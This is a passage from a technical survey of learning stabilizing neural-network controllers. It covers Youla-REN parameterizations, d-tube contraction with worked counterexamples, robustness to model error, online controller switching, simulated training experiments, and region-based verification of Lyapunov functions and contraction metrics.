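| Long run | −1.44 | 1.33 | 6.31, −0.92, −9.33, repeating | 1.71, 2.86, 0.57, repeating |

The first run settles at −13/9, and the second enters a three-step cycle. Small deviations from either response die out, so the two runs never meet and the loop is not contracting. It is also not Lipschitz, because the difference between the outputs persists even though both runs have the same inputs.

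The innovation obeys ỹ(t+1) = 0.5(|x(t)| − |x̂(t)|) + 2. This equals 0.5ỹ(t) + 2 when both states are positive and −0.5ỹ(t) + 2 when both are negative. The correction moves the states across zero and so affects which formula applies next, creating a new feedback loop that a linear plant avoids. The failure does not require the kink in the absolute value, since *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* reports the same failure for 0.5 sin x with the correction 10ỹ and a constant disturbance of 1.

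In this small example, a better observer would fix the problem because the sensor measures the whole state. With x̂(t+1) = 0.5|y(t)| + u(t), the innovation is 2 at every step after the first and the correction is −7.5. The plant then follows x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| − 5.5 and converges to −3.67 from every initial state. Such an observer is not generally possible for a plant with unmeasured states.

### The property that survives

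The two runs remain within a limited distance of each other, and Barbara and colleagues turn this into a definition. A closed loop with state χ is *d-tube contracting* if any two runs with the same known inputs and the same disturbance d satisfy

|Δχ(t)| ≤ καᵗ + γ₁ max|d|,

where κ depends on the starting states and the maximum runs over the disturbances so far. The effect of the start fades until the runs lie within a tube whose width is proportional to the largest disturbance. A matching d-tube Lipschitz property says that the loop responds smoothly to known inputs, while its response to unknown ones is only bounded. Both properties hold for every contracting and Lipschitz Q if the base loop is contracting and Lipschitz and the observer meets the earlier assumptions, together with mild Lipschitz conditions on how inputs enter the dynamics. This is stronger than finite-gain stability and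 weaker than contraction.

In the counterexample, if |w| never exceeds W, the innovation eventually stays within 2W of zero, so the innovations of two runs differ by at most 4W. Since the correction has a slope of 5, the corrections differ by at most 20W. The plant at most doubles this difference, which gives a tube width of 40W. For W = 2 the width is 80, while the largest gap between the two long-run responses is about 7.9. A steeper correction widens the guaranteed tube but cannot make the states unbounded.

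Without disturbances, the tube shrinks to zero width and all runs converge exponentially. The bound still includes both runs' initial estimation errors, so two runs that start very close together may move apart for a while before converging. The 2023 paper calls this *contraction with transients*. If the initial estimates are also exact, the result is ordinary contraction.

In practice, the observer should receive every disturbance that can be measured or predicted. If the observer in the counterexample received w = 2 as an input, it would compute x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t) + 2. The innovation would then at least halve at each step, the correction would soon be zero, and both runs would converge to 4.

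### Restoring contraction with a gain limit

If unknown disturbances are unavoidable and the application needs contraction, the designer can limit Q. The plant, base controller and observer together form one system that turns corrections into innovations. If this system and Q are both contracting, with incremental gains μ and γ, and μγ < 1, then the whole loop is contracting and Lipschitz by the incremental small-gain theorem. Barbara and colleagues state the condition more generally, with incremental IQCs and the filters described earlier.

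In the counterexample, the plant and the observer each have a gain of 2 from u, so the innovation has a gain of at most 4. Any Q with a bound below 1/4 is therefore safe. The correction that failed was 20 times steeper than this limit. The limit comes from a crude estimate, so somewhat steeper corrections may also be safe.

A residual policy, which acts on y directly, has to satisfy a similar condition that uses the gain from corrections to measurements. The Youla condition uses the gain from corrections to prediction errors, which is zero for a linear plant with an exact model, so Q needs no limit in that case.

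### Which controllers the construction includes

For partly measured nonlinear plants, the construction includes some controllers that are only d-tube contracting. A second set of results addresses whether it also leaves out some that are fully contracting.

Any controller π can be written in Youla form by building Q from copies of π, the observer and the base controller, and having Q output the difference between π's action and the base action. Adding the base action back gives π's action exactly. This construction doesn't guarantee that Q is stable, but Barbara and colleagues prove that Q is contracting and Lipschitz if the base controller has both properties and π also stabilizes the observer when the innovations act on it as disturbances.

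The second condition is hard to check, but it holds for a common design in which the observer is a model plus a Lipschitz function of the innovation, x̂(t+1) = f(x̂, u) + L(ỹ), and the base controller treats x̂ as the true state. The observer then behaves like a copy of the plant with disturbance L(ỹ) and sensor noise ỹ, as in the linear proof. Every controller that makes the real loop contracting and Lipschitz under disturbances therefore has a valid Q.

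This design still includes every fully contracting controller. But unless the designer also imposes the gain limit, training may produce a controller with only the weaker property, as in the counterexample.

### Treating whole signals as the unknowns

*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) gives a similar construction without states or observers. It describes the plant as an *operator* G that maps the whole sequence of past inputs to the output. It uses ℓp-stability, which requires every disturbance with a finite p-norm to produce signals with a finite p-norm. For p = 2, a finite norm means a finite sum of squares. For p = ∞, stability means that bounded disturbances produce bounded signals.

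Their approach is related to *system-level synthesis*, in which the designer chooses the closed loop's response to disturbances first and computes the controller from it. For a linear plant, the achievable responses satisfy linear equations. For a nonlinear plant they do not, so Galimberti and colleagues generate the responses from a free stable operator Q. If the plant is stable and has a finite incremental gain γ, the controller is

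ω = y − G(u), u = Q(ω).

Suppose a disturbance d is added to u on its way to the plant, and noise v to the measurement. Then y = G(u + d) + v, and

ω = v + G(u + d) − G(u).

For any Q, ‖ω‖ is at most ‖v‖ + γ‖d‖. The same limit on ω keeps the counterexample bounded. Without d, ω equals v and the decoupling is complete. Galimberti and colleagues prove that every controller of this form ℓp-stabilizes such a plant, and that every ℓp-stabilizing controller can be written in this form. The structure, in which the controller contains a model of the plant, is known as *internal model control*. They also show that the closed loop can have stronger properties, such as incremental stability, if the input disturbances are measurable or can be reconstructed one step later.

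The paper extends the result to plants with a base controller and presents this as a way to handle unstable plants. But the theorem still assumes that the plant alone has a finite incremental gain, which an unstable plant such as x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) lacks. If a model ran in parallel with that plant, any error between their states would grow by 20 per cent per step. A designer can instead stabilize the plant first and treat the stabilized loop as G, or use an observer that corrects itself from measurements, as Barbara and colleagues do.

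The operator form covers plants that change over time and suits networks of subsystems with local controllers. These controllers need two rounds of communication per time step and a communication link wherever one subsystem influences another. An operator that uses the entire past would need more and more storage over time, so in practice Q is again a system with a finite state, such as a REN.

### When the model is wrong

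"Every parameter value" presupposes a correct model. Suppose the motor in the scalar plant is 10 per cent stronger than assumed, so that the plant is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.11u(t) while the parallel model still uses 0.1. The innovation now depends on the control input:

ỹ(t+1) = 0.8ỹ(t) + 0.01u(t).

If u = qỹ, the innovation is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.01q at each step. For q = 21 this factor is 1.01, so the loop diverges. With the exact model, the loop would have been stable for any q.

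Galimberti and colleagues prove that the loop remains stable if the gain of Q is below 1/γ_Δ, where γ_Δ is the gain of the difference between the real plant and the model. Here γ_Δ = 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, so the limit is 20. A condition on gain alone cannot have a higher limit, as the choice q = 21 shows. The Youla parameter that reproduces u = −8y has a gain of 14.4, which is below this limit. A small-gain test on the plant itself would allow a policy gain of only 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8.

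The test is still conservative for a given controller. It certifies u = −8y for motor errors up to about 14 per cent, while the real loop is stable until the motor reaches 2.25 times its assumed strength. If a stable linear model differs from the plant only in its starting state, any stable Q is safe, because the resulting error fades whatever the input.

In practice, γ_Δ is usually unknown. Galimberti and colleagues suggest lowering the gain of Q until the loop is stable, which is a reasonable tuning procedure but gives no guarantee of stability before the controller runs.

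### Replacing the controller while it runs

So far Q stays fixed after training. A robot may need a new Q if its task or surroundings change, but switching between stabilizing controllers can destabilize a loop. The two stable matrices from the first section, with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (2, 0.5), illustrate this. Applying the second and then the first takes the state (1, 0) to (0, 2) and then to (4, 0), so alternating between them makes the state grow without limit.

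Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, give a rule for safe updates. They assume a measured state, a model accurate enough to reconstruct each disturbance, and a plant that is stable or already stabilized, with a known bound

‖x‖ ≤ γ_F(‖u‖ + ‖w‖),

in which the starting state counts as the first disturbance. Each new controller starts with empty memory. Its first input is the current state and its later inputs are the reconstructed disturbances, as if the run had just begun. If the new controller has gain γᵢ and takes over at time tᵢ, the states until the next update satisfy

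‖x‖ ≤ γ_F(γᵢ + 1)(|x(tᵢ)| + ‖w‖),

with both norms taken over that interval.

The disturbance terms of all the intervals add up to something finite. The terms in |x(tᵢ)| might not, because every update adds another one. The rule therefore gives each update a budget rᵢ and permits the update only if

γ_F(γᵢ + 1)|x(tᵢ)| ≤ rᵢ.

The budgets must form a sequence with a finite p-norm, and all the gains must stay below a common limit. The loop is then ℓp-stable after any number of updates.

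The restriction comes from giving the new controller the current state. If it received only the disturbances that follow, those disturbances would bound its output, and with an exact model no budget would be necessary. But it would then not correct any existing deviation, leaving that to the plant's own stability.

For the scalar plant with w added to the state, γ_F = 5. With a budget of 1, a state of size 0.05 allows a new controller with a gain of up to 3, a state of 0.1 allows a gain of up to 1, and a state of 0.2 allows no update. In the *time-scheduled* version, the computer attempts an update at fixed intervals and calculates the permitted gain from the measured state. If no gain is permitted, it keeps the old controller. In the *state-triggered* version, the designer fixes the gain, and the computer waits to update the controller until the state is small enough.

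Saccani and colleagues tested the first version in simulation, with RENs of prescribed gain as the controllers. Two robots had to pass through a narrow valley, and the computer tried to update the controller's parameters every two steps. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35.1 per cent lower than with a fixed controller trained in advance, and 40.3 per cent lower with sudden pushes added. In a second task with moving obstacles, online updating also had a lower and less variable cost than both the fixed controller and a planner that recomputed a sequence of inputs at every step. Stability does not depend on finding the best parameters, so the optimizer could stop early, after 100 passes. On a real robot, those passes would have to fit into the 0.05 seconds between measurements.

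For p = 2, persistent noise eventually stops the rule from permitting updates, because the budgets must shrink towards zero while noise keeps the state away from zero. The moving-obstacle test had noise throughout its 300 steps, and the analysis assumes there is none afterwards. For p = ∞, the budgets only have to stay bounded. Saccani and colleagues prove that if the budgets include a part proportional to the largest disturbance, the effect of the starting state fades and the remaining error is proportional to that disturbance. The designer then needs to know how large the disturbances can be. The theorem does not establish contraction in either case.

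Incremental stability offers another way to switch safely. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) considers a fixed set of Lipschitz controllers that share known constants for exponential and incremental stability. After a switch, the effect of the previous controller decays exponentially, so each switch adds only a bounded amount to the total loss. That total can still grow with the number of switches, whereas the budget rule allows any number of updates but only when the state is small enough.

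## Training stabilizing controllers: what the experiments show

If its assumptions hold, the Youla parameterization guarantees stability before training starts, so training only has to reduce an objective such as tracking error plus control effort. Nearly all the published tests of this approach discussed here use small simulated plants, and the most informative ones compare it with controllers without this guarantee.

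### From base controller to gradient step

Barbara and colleagues build and train a Youla-REN in this order:

1. Design a base controller that stabilizes the plant. For linear plants they use a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which minimizes an average quadratic cost under Gaussian noise.
2. Build an observer. An LQG controller already contains one, the Kalman filter.
3. If the model is uncertain, compute the largest gain from corrections to innovations over the assumed range of plants, and keep the REN's gain below its reciprocal. With an exact linear model, the REN needs no limit.
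4. Draw a batch of starting states, disturbances and uncertain plant parameters, and simulate the closed loop for a fixed time, the *training horizon*. Each simulated run is a *rollout*.
5. Differentiate the average cost with respect to the REN's free parameters, going backwards through every time step of the policy and the simulator. Take a gradient step and return to step 4.

A small example shows what the Youla structure changes in the last step. Let the plant x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u(t) start at 1 and its parallel observer at 0. With the correction u = qỹ, the innovation is 0.8ᵗ for every q, and the sum of squared states over an unlimited run is

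2.78 + 1.23q + 0.35q².

This sum is finite for every q and lowest near q = −1.8. With direct feedback u = −ky, the sum is 1/(1 − (0.8 − 0.1k)²), which tends to infinity as k approaches 18. A gradient step can push k past 18, and a short rollout may not reveal the resulting instability. Over 20 steps, the cost is about 17 for the stable gain k = 17.9 and about 24 for the unstable gain k = 18.1.

### A cost that rewards doing nothing

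The first experiment by Barbara and colleagues uses a cost that contains no reason to keep the plant stable. Without noise, the plant is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₃, ẋ₂ = x₁² − x₂ − 2x₁x₃ + x₃, ẋ₃ = −x₂ + u,

and the sensors measure x₂ and x₃. The cost at each step is |u| plus 500 times any excess of |u| over a soft limit. The cheapest policy is u = 0, which Barbara and colleagues describe as unstable. The instability appears only at larger states, because the linearized plant is stable near the origin. From the state (10, 0, 10), the uncontrolled plant diverges.

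The base controller u = x₂ − 1.5x₃ cancels x₂ in the last equation and leaves ẋ₃ = −1.5x₃. The state x₃ decays first, then x₁, which follows x₃, and finally x₂. Training started from this controller with ten random seeds. The trained Youla-RENs had a much lower cost than the base controller. They kept the input near zero and exceeded the soft limit only briefly. The plant stayed stable even though the cost did not reward stability.

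Barbara and colleagues state that the base loop satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The loop as printed can satisfy them only for disturbances of limited size. A constant disturbance c in the first equation moves x₁ to c and x₂ to c², so no single gain bound holds for all c. The simulated noise was small, which probably kept the loop well within the range where a bound exists.

### An optimum at the edge of instability

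The second plant is a classic example from 1978, which John Doyle used to show that optimal LQG controllers can have arbitrarily small stability margins:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The cost is the integral of q²(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Barbara and colleagues used q = 1,000 and variances of 1,000 for w and 1 for v.

In continuous time, the optimal controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q²) ≈ 1,002. Its observer corrects both states with the gain d = 2 + √(4 + 1,000) ≈ 33.7. If the real motor is m times as strong as the model assumes, the product of the loop's four eigenvalues is

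1 + (1 − m)fd.

The loop is stable only if the product is positive, so m must be below 1 + 1/(fd) ≈ 1.00003. A motor that is 0.003 per cent too strong destabilizes the optimal loop.

An instability near this edge can also be very slow. Even with exact state feedback, the optimal loop has a mode that decays at only 1/q = 0.001 per second. Sampling every 0.01 seconds, as in the experiment, changes the gains but hardly affects this mode. If a policy made such a mode grow at the same rate, the mode would grow by about 10 per cent in 100 seconds and by a factor of 2.7 in 1,000 seconds.

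Barbara and colleagues started from an LQG controller designed for much weaker disturbances and trained two kinds of policy over a 100-second horizon, with ten seeds each. The Youla-REN received the innovations, while the Residual-REN received the measurements directly. The Youla-RENs converged smoothly to a near-optimal cost. The Residual-RENs' cost fluctuated strongly during training and never came close to that level. With slightly smaller learning rates, the Residual-RENs barely improved on the base controller, and with larger ones they did worse.

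Some Residual-REN policies were visibly unstable during training. Others had a lower cost than the base controller over the training horizon but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN policies remained stable in those tests at every stage of training.

Both designs used the same base controller and the same type of network, so the difference comes mainly from the network's input. But the Youla guarantee depends on the model and does not increase the optimal policy's margin. As training approaches that optimum, the policy tolerates less error in the motor's strength. On real hardware, a designer would have to include such errors in step 3 or choose a less aggressive cost function.

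### A pole of unknown mass

The third experiment does include model error. The plant is a linearized cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole. The cart has a mass of 1 kilogram, and the pole is 10 metres long with a mass that can be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. The observer's model uses a pole mass of 0.2 kilograms, so with any other mass the corrections affect later innovations.

Barbara and colleagues therefore limited the REN's gain and placed the filter

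W₂(s) = (s + 3)⁴ / (ν(s + 50)⁴)

before it. The filter weakens slow signals relative to fast ones, which lets the policy react strongly when the pole suddenly tips. They also chose a Kalman filter that keeps the base loop stable over the whole mass range. Each training batch contained 64 random masses and starting states.

The Youla-REN quickly reached a near-optimal cost and stayed stable in tests eight times as long as the training horizon. The main comparison was with an LSTM that received the measurements directly and had no gain limit. The LSTM performed well over most of the mass range, but with a light pole it diverged after the training horizon, having followed nearly the same path as the Youla-REN until then.

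Feedforward networks and LSTMs without a base controller did worse. Over many random initializations, they did not reliably learn to stabilize the cart-pole. The LSTMs that succeeded needed many more training passes to reach a cost similar to the Youla-REN's, and even the best became unstable beyond the training horizon. Barbara and colleagues searched over learning rates for these baselines but acknowledge that longer training horizons or more tuning might produce stable controllers.

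They then removed one component of the Youla-REN at a time. The sensitivities in the table equal γ times the filter's gain, which is calculated from the formula for W₂ at very low and very high frequencies.

| Design | γ | ν | Permitted sensitivity, slow signals | Permitted sensitivity, fast signals | Cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Youla-REN | 1.7 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 3,400 | Lowest |
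| Linear Youla parameter | 1.7 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 3,400 | Much higher |
| No filter | 120 | – | 120 | 120 | Higher |
| Residual instead of Youla | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 15 | Far higher |

The gain limit is 1.7 for the Youla design and 0.15 for the residual design. The residual design's filter also passes signals 20 times more weakly, so its permitted sensitivity is about 230 times lower at every frequency. The small-gain theorem requires this lower limit because the residual design's network receives the measurements, which contain the plant's full response to the corrections, whereas the Youla design's network receives the innovations, which contain only the part caused by the model's incorrect mass.

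Without the filter, the sensitivity limit is 120 at all frequencies. The filter raises the limit above about 4 Hz and lowers it below that frequency, which suits this task better.

The nonlinear Youla-REN nearly matched an LQG controller that knows the true mass and uses fixed gains. It outperformed both the linear version and an LQG controller designed for a mass of 0.2 kilograms. Barbara and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear network learned to adapt to the mass. This is plausible because the innovations contain information about the mass and the network has memory, but the costs alone do not show how the network performed better.

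The range of pole masses is also less demanding than it looks. In this model, a 0.35-kilogram pole falls only about 9 per cent faster than a 0.14-kilogram one, although it pulls on the cart 2.5 times as hard. Varying the pole's length would change the speed of the fall much more.

### Earlier tests, with and without exact gradients

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested Youla-RENs on a cart-pole with a half-metre pole and a known mass. The policies received only the cart's position and the pole's angle. One task had a quadratic cost and a horizon of 50 steps. The other had a horizon of 100 steps and heavily penalized inputs above 2, as would suit an electric motor that can exceed its continuous current limit only briefly. The optimal policy for the second task is nonlinear.

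Over ten seeds, the Youla-REN reached the lowest cost in the fewest training passes. An LSTM used as the Youla parameter had a similar final cost but learned more slowly and gave no guarantee of stability. Every type of network did better with innovations as input than with direct measurements, so part of the Youla-REN's advantage comes from the Youla structure rather than the REN.

Wang and colleagues also compared their Youla-REN with the projection method of Gu and colleagues, which solves a semidefinite program after each gradient step. With 20 neurons, one training pass took 0.03 seconds for the Youla-REN and 0.64 seconds for projection. With 140 neurons, the times were 0.18 and 36.76 seconds, so projection took about 200 times as long. The implementations used different software, but that does not explain why the gap widened so much with size.

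The researchers repeated the training without the simulator's derivatives, using *random search*. This method tests the policy with a small random vector added to its parameters, then with the same vector subtracted, and estimates the slope from the difference in cost. The final costs were similar to those with exact gradients. Every policy tried in this search is stabilizing if the model is right, which would matter for learning directly on a machine. The comparison left out the projection method because it is hard to combine with random search.

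*Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* extended the experiments to nonlinear plants in 2023, again using random search. The tasks were to hold a steel ball at a height of 5 centimetres with an electromagnet and to swing up a pendulum on a rotating arm. Training used six seeds and 100 time steps per rollout. On the magnet task, the Youla-REN had a lower cost than an LSTM with direct feedback, but the LSTM did slightly better on the pendulum. Both improved greatly on their base controllers, and the best policies matched nonlinear model predictive control. REN and LSTM policies trained without a base controller did worse than the base controllers alone.

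The LSTM on the pendulum was highly sensitive to adversarial measurement errors. Limiting the REN's gain generally let the loop withstand larger attacks but worsened its performance without attacks. On the pendulum, however, the tightest gain limit, 25, made the policy less robust again.

The theorem probably does not cover the swing-up task. The base controller pumps energy into the pendulum and switches to a linear balancing law within 30 degrees of upright. Such a switch normally makes the torque jump, which would violate the theorem's assumption that the functions are Lipschitz. The good results on this task are therefore better evidence for the architecture than for the certificate.

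Two design choices affected how well a Youla-REN trained in these experiments. On the magnet task, a fast observer made the innovations vanish before the network could make much use of them. A separate, slower observer gave the network useful input for longer. Replacing the square 128 × 128 matrix X, from which the REN's weights are computed, with a 16 × 128 matrix made training faster and improved the policies. This change did not affect stability, because XᵀX + εI is positive definite for either shape.

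### Control design as a convex problem

For a linear plant, the random REN that Revay and colleagues used as a Youla parameter in 2021 makes control design a convex problem. Training adjusts only the output weights θ, in four steps:

1. Choose a set of test disturbances and compute the innovations they cause. For a linear plant with an exact model, these do not depend on θ.
2. Run the random REN on the innovations and record the signals that its output weights will combine.
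3. Pass each recorded signal through the stabilized plant. The closed-loop response is the base response plus a sum of these results weighted by θ.
4. Minimize the cost over θ, subject to any limits on the inputs and states.

The response is a linear function of θ plus a constant, so the problem is convex if the cost and constraints are convex. A solver can then find the best θ for that random network.

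In the example, a stable second-order plant receives step disturbances of magnitude up to 10, and the control input must satisfy |u| ≤ 5. The cost is the sum of the output's absolute values. The training disturbance lasts 25,000 time steps and takes a new random level every 50 time steps.

The input limit makes a nonlinear policy worthwhile. The disturbance enters the plant where the control input does, so a policy can cancel a constant disturbance of 4 with u = −4. But a linear policy responds in proportion to the disturbance, so to keep the input within 5 when the disturbance is 10, it can cancel at most half of any constant disturbance, even a small one. The trained REN drove the output quickly to zero after small disturbances and limited its response to large ones. The linear design, which also used a random stable system, left a lasting error even after small disturbances.

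Stability holds for every θ and every disturbance, but the solver enforces |u| ≤ 5 only on the training signals, so a different disturbance could push the input past the limit. If the motor then clips the command, the stability proof, which assumes a linear loop, no longer applies unless the observer receives the clipped input and the designer accounts for the clipping in the base loop.

### From simulated plants to machines

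The plants in these control experiments have at most four states, and all the results come from simulation with a known model or a known range of models. Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester co-authored every paper in this group, and the research teams tuned the baselines themselves. Other researchers have used RENs inside stabilizing controllers, but in set-ups that do not replicate these comparisons. Saccani and colleagues, for example, used them for robots that update their policies online.

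Sampling adds another difference between a simulated plant and a real one. The cart-pole models and both continuous-time examples from 2025 use forward Euler. In the 2021 cart-pole model, which has a half-metre pole and 0.08-second steps, the unstable mode grows by 39 per cent per step, compared with 47 per cent in the exact solution of the same linear equations. A certificate for the Euler model covers the real pole only if the allowed model error includes this difference. For the 10-metre pole with 0.02-second steps, the two growth rates differ by at most 0.03 percentage points.

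The robot arm that lifted dumbbells with a REN encoder tested a contracting, gain-bounded network on hardware, but the network's bounds did not certify the closed loop. A certified controller for such an arm would need a good nonlinear observer and a bound on the gain from corrections to innovations over all the loads the arm might carry. Barbara and colleagues say tight estimates of this gain are critical for complex systems such as robots. Step 3 restricts the policy more than necessary if the estimate is too high, and the certificate is false if the estimate is too low.

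### Software

Barbara and colleagues ran the 2025 Youla-REN experiments with RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, a package for the Julia programming language that implements RENs and other networks with built-in bounds. The 2023 experiments used the Julia package RobustEquilibriumNetworks.jl. The researchers published the code for both sets of experiments.

For Python, Barbara and colleagues released code for R2DNs and acyclic RENs with their R2DN paper. It uses JAX, a library that differentiates programs automatically and runs them on GPUs. The code also computes gradients for acyclic RENs more efficiently than earlier implementations. Those used the triangular shape of D₁₁ only to evaluate the network. The newer code uses it for the gradient too, working through the neurons in reverse order, from the last to the first:

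v̄ᵢ = φ′(vᵢ)(gᵢ + Σₖ Dₖᵢv̄ₖ), summed over k > i.

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's output, with the other neurons held fixed. Dₖᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron k, and v̄ᵢ is the resulting derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's input. One loop therefore replaces solving a full matrix equation.

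## Checking a nonlinear closed loop region by region

The Youla construction requires a base controller that stabilizes the plant. For a nonlinear plant, a designer may have only a controller that works near the equilibrium. One alternative is to train two neural networks together, a controller and a function that certifies its stability. A computer then checks whether the certificate's conditions hold at every state in a bounded region.

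### Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics

A *Lyapunov function* V gives each state a number that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and smaller after every time step:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)), with κ between 0 and 1.

The check covers all states x that lie in a box and have V(x) below a threshold ρ. It must also show that the next state from each of them is still in the box. These states then form a region of attraction, because a run that starts in this set never leaves it and V falls towards zero. The LMI certificates for linear plants use a quadratic V, whereas a network can give V other shapes.

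A *contraction metric* measures the distance between two runs instead. It is a positive definite matrix M(x) that may vary with the state x. A small difference δ at x has length √(δᵀM(x)δ), and the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them. If each step shortens every small difference by at least a fixed factor, it also shortens paths, so the runs converge to each other as long as the paths stay inside the region. The fixed matrix P of a REN is the special case in which M is constant.

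Letting M vary with x extends the region where the loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t)) can be proved contracting. With a fixed distance measure, the proof reached only about ±1.44, although the state converges from anywhere within ±5. If M(x) = e^(2|x|), the measured length of a small gap at x is e^|x| times its ordinary length. At x = 4, one step stretches the gap by 20 per cent but also moves it 0.2 closer to zero, where the factor e^|x| is 18 per cent smaller. The gap's measured length therefore shrinks by almost 2 per cent. Gaps closer to zero shrink faster, so the loop is contracting on the whole interval from −4 to 4.

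### How a Lipschitz bound turns checks into a proof

A computer can test only finitely many states, but a Lipschitz bound extends the result to the states between them. Let h(x) = V(x(t+1)) − (1 − κ)V(x(t)), which must never be positive. Suppose h has Lipschitz bound 10 and is at most −0.05 at every state checked. Within 0.005 of a checked state, h can rise by at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, so it cannot become positive. The condition is therefore proved for the whole region once every state in it lies within 0.005 of a checked one.

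In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the point farthest from a regular grid is √d/2 times the grid spacing from its nearest grid point. In four dimensions this distance equals the spacing, so the grid needs 200 points along each side, or 200⁴ = 1.6 billion in total. The grid needs about 20,000 points in two dimensions, about 2 × 10¹⁴ in six, and 10²⁵ in ten.

A smaller Lipschitz bound on the policy reduces these numbers. Suppose V has Lipschitz bound 1 and the plant's next state changes by at most one unit per unit of state or control input. A policy with γ = 8 then gives h a Lipschitz bound of at most 1 + 8 + 1 = 10, while γ = 3 gives 5. For the same margin, halving the bound means the four-dimensional grid needs one-sixteenth as many points. Dividing V by a constant doesn't reduce the number of points, because the margin shrinks by the same factor as the bound. In *Learning Robust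 Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) warn that with a fixed numerical tolerance, the apparent speedup from such scaling is only a loss of relative precision.

No grid can provide a margin at the equilibrium, where h is zero. Wei and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around it, as several earlier methods do.

### Interval bounds on the contraction condition

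The grid is unnecessary if the computer can bound the condition over a whole box of states. Interval arithmetic gives bounds that are always valid but can be very loose, because it treats each appearance of a variable as a separate unknown.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, reduce this looseness by rearranging the contraction condition. They write M = ΘᵀΘ and train a network to produce Θ. With a single state, the usual continuous-time condition is

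2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ² ≤ 0,

where J is the slope of the closed loop's dynamics, Θ̇ is the rate at which Θ changes along the motion and c is the contraction rate. The same expression can be written as 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)). Suppose Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Intervals then put the usual form between −5.75 and 1.5, which proves nothing, but they put the rearranged form between −5 and 0, which proves contraction.

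With n states, the result is a matrix whose n² entries each have a lower and an upper limit. Testing every combination of limits would take 2^(n²) checks, more than 10³⁰ for ten states. A theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten states, without loss of accuracy, and a GPU can test them in parallel. Davydov's earlier partitioning method used a cruder test that replaces the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. For the 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1, this raises the largest eigenvalue from 0 to 1, so the matrix fails the cruder test even though it satisfies the condition.

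Harapanahalli and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor with ten states for position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The verified region allows positions from −10 to 10 and velocities from −5 to 5 along each axis, thrust up to a third above or below its hovering value, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees. They divided only thrust, roll and pitch into smaller intervals, which gave 729 boxes. Training started from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for the plant linearized at hover, and enlarged the region in 100 stages. Training took 736 seconds on a desktop GPU, including 164 seconds of compilation. The bounds computed for the boxes during training also serve as the proof.

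The finished policy π can also follow a reference path with states x′ and inputs u′ by applying u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′, which takes only two evaluations of the network. This works if M doesn't vary in the directions in which the inputs push the state, so for the quadrotor M depends only on position and velocity.

The guarantee is weaker than the size of the region suggests. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that the quadrotor stays inside the region, and some simulated runs left it before the controller brought them back. Their networks also had to meet only loose requirements, a contraction rate of 0.001 and eigenvalues of M between 0.01 and 100. Under these requirements alone, the gap between two runs could grow a hundredfold at first and might take 77 minutes to return to its original size. Their simplest test for staying inside the region requires the starting error to be at most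 a hundredth of the distance from the reference to the region's edge. For a hovering quadrotor, whose roll may not exceed 0.39 radians, that is an error of about 0.004. The simulated runs started much farther away and still converged, but this test does not cover them.

### Neural contraction metrics and α,β-CROWN

If the bound over a box is too loose, a verifier can split the box and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this with *linear bound propagation*, which passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer and loses less information than plain intervals.

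Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, use α,β-CROWN to verify contraction without derivatives. This matters because a ReLU policy has kinks, where the slope matrix J does not exist. For each state x and each nearby state y, with next states f(x) and f(y), they require

(f(x) − f(y))ᵀM(f(x))(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ ρ²(x − y)ᵀM(x)(x − y), with ρ below 1.

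They prove that if this holds for all pairs closer than some fixed distance, the loop is contracting on the whole region. The region must be one that no run can leave, so they first find it by verifying a Lyapunov function. During training, they then search for pairs that violate the condition and adjust M to remove them.

They tested four plants with two states each. The table gives the share of the region of attraction on which they verified contraction.

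| Plant | Learned metric | Constant metric | Verification time, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 s |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 s |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 h |

Only the pendulum has a neural controller. Yang and colleagues had published it with a Lyapunov function in 2024, and Li and colleagues reused it, so they learned only the certificate. Verifying Lyapunov functions for two of the 2024 pendulum controllers took about half a minute each. Verifying contraction took longer, probably in part because the proof must cover pairs of states, which makes the search four-dimensional instead of two-dimensional.

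### Training with the verifier's own bounds

The 2024 method searched for individual states that violated the Lyapunov condition and trained on them. The resulting networks may satisfy the condition but still be slow to verify, because the training did not account for how loose the verifier's bounds would be.

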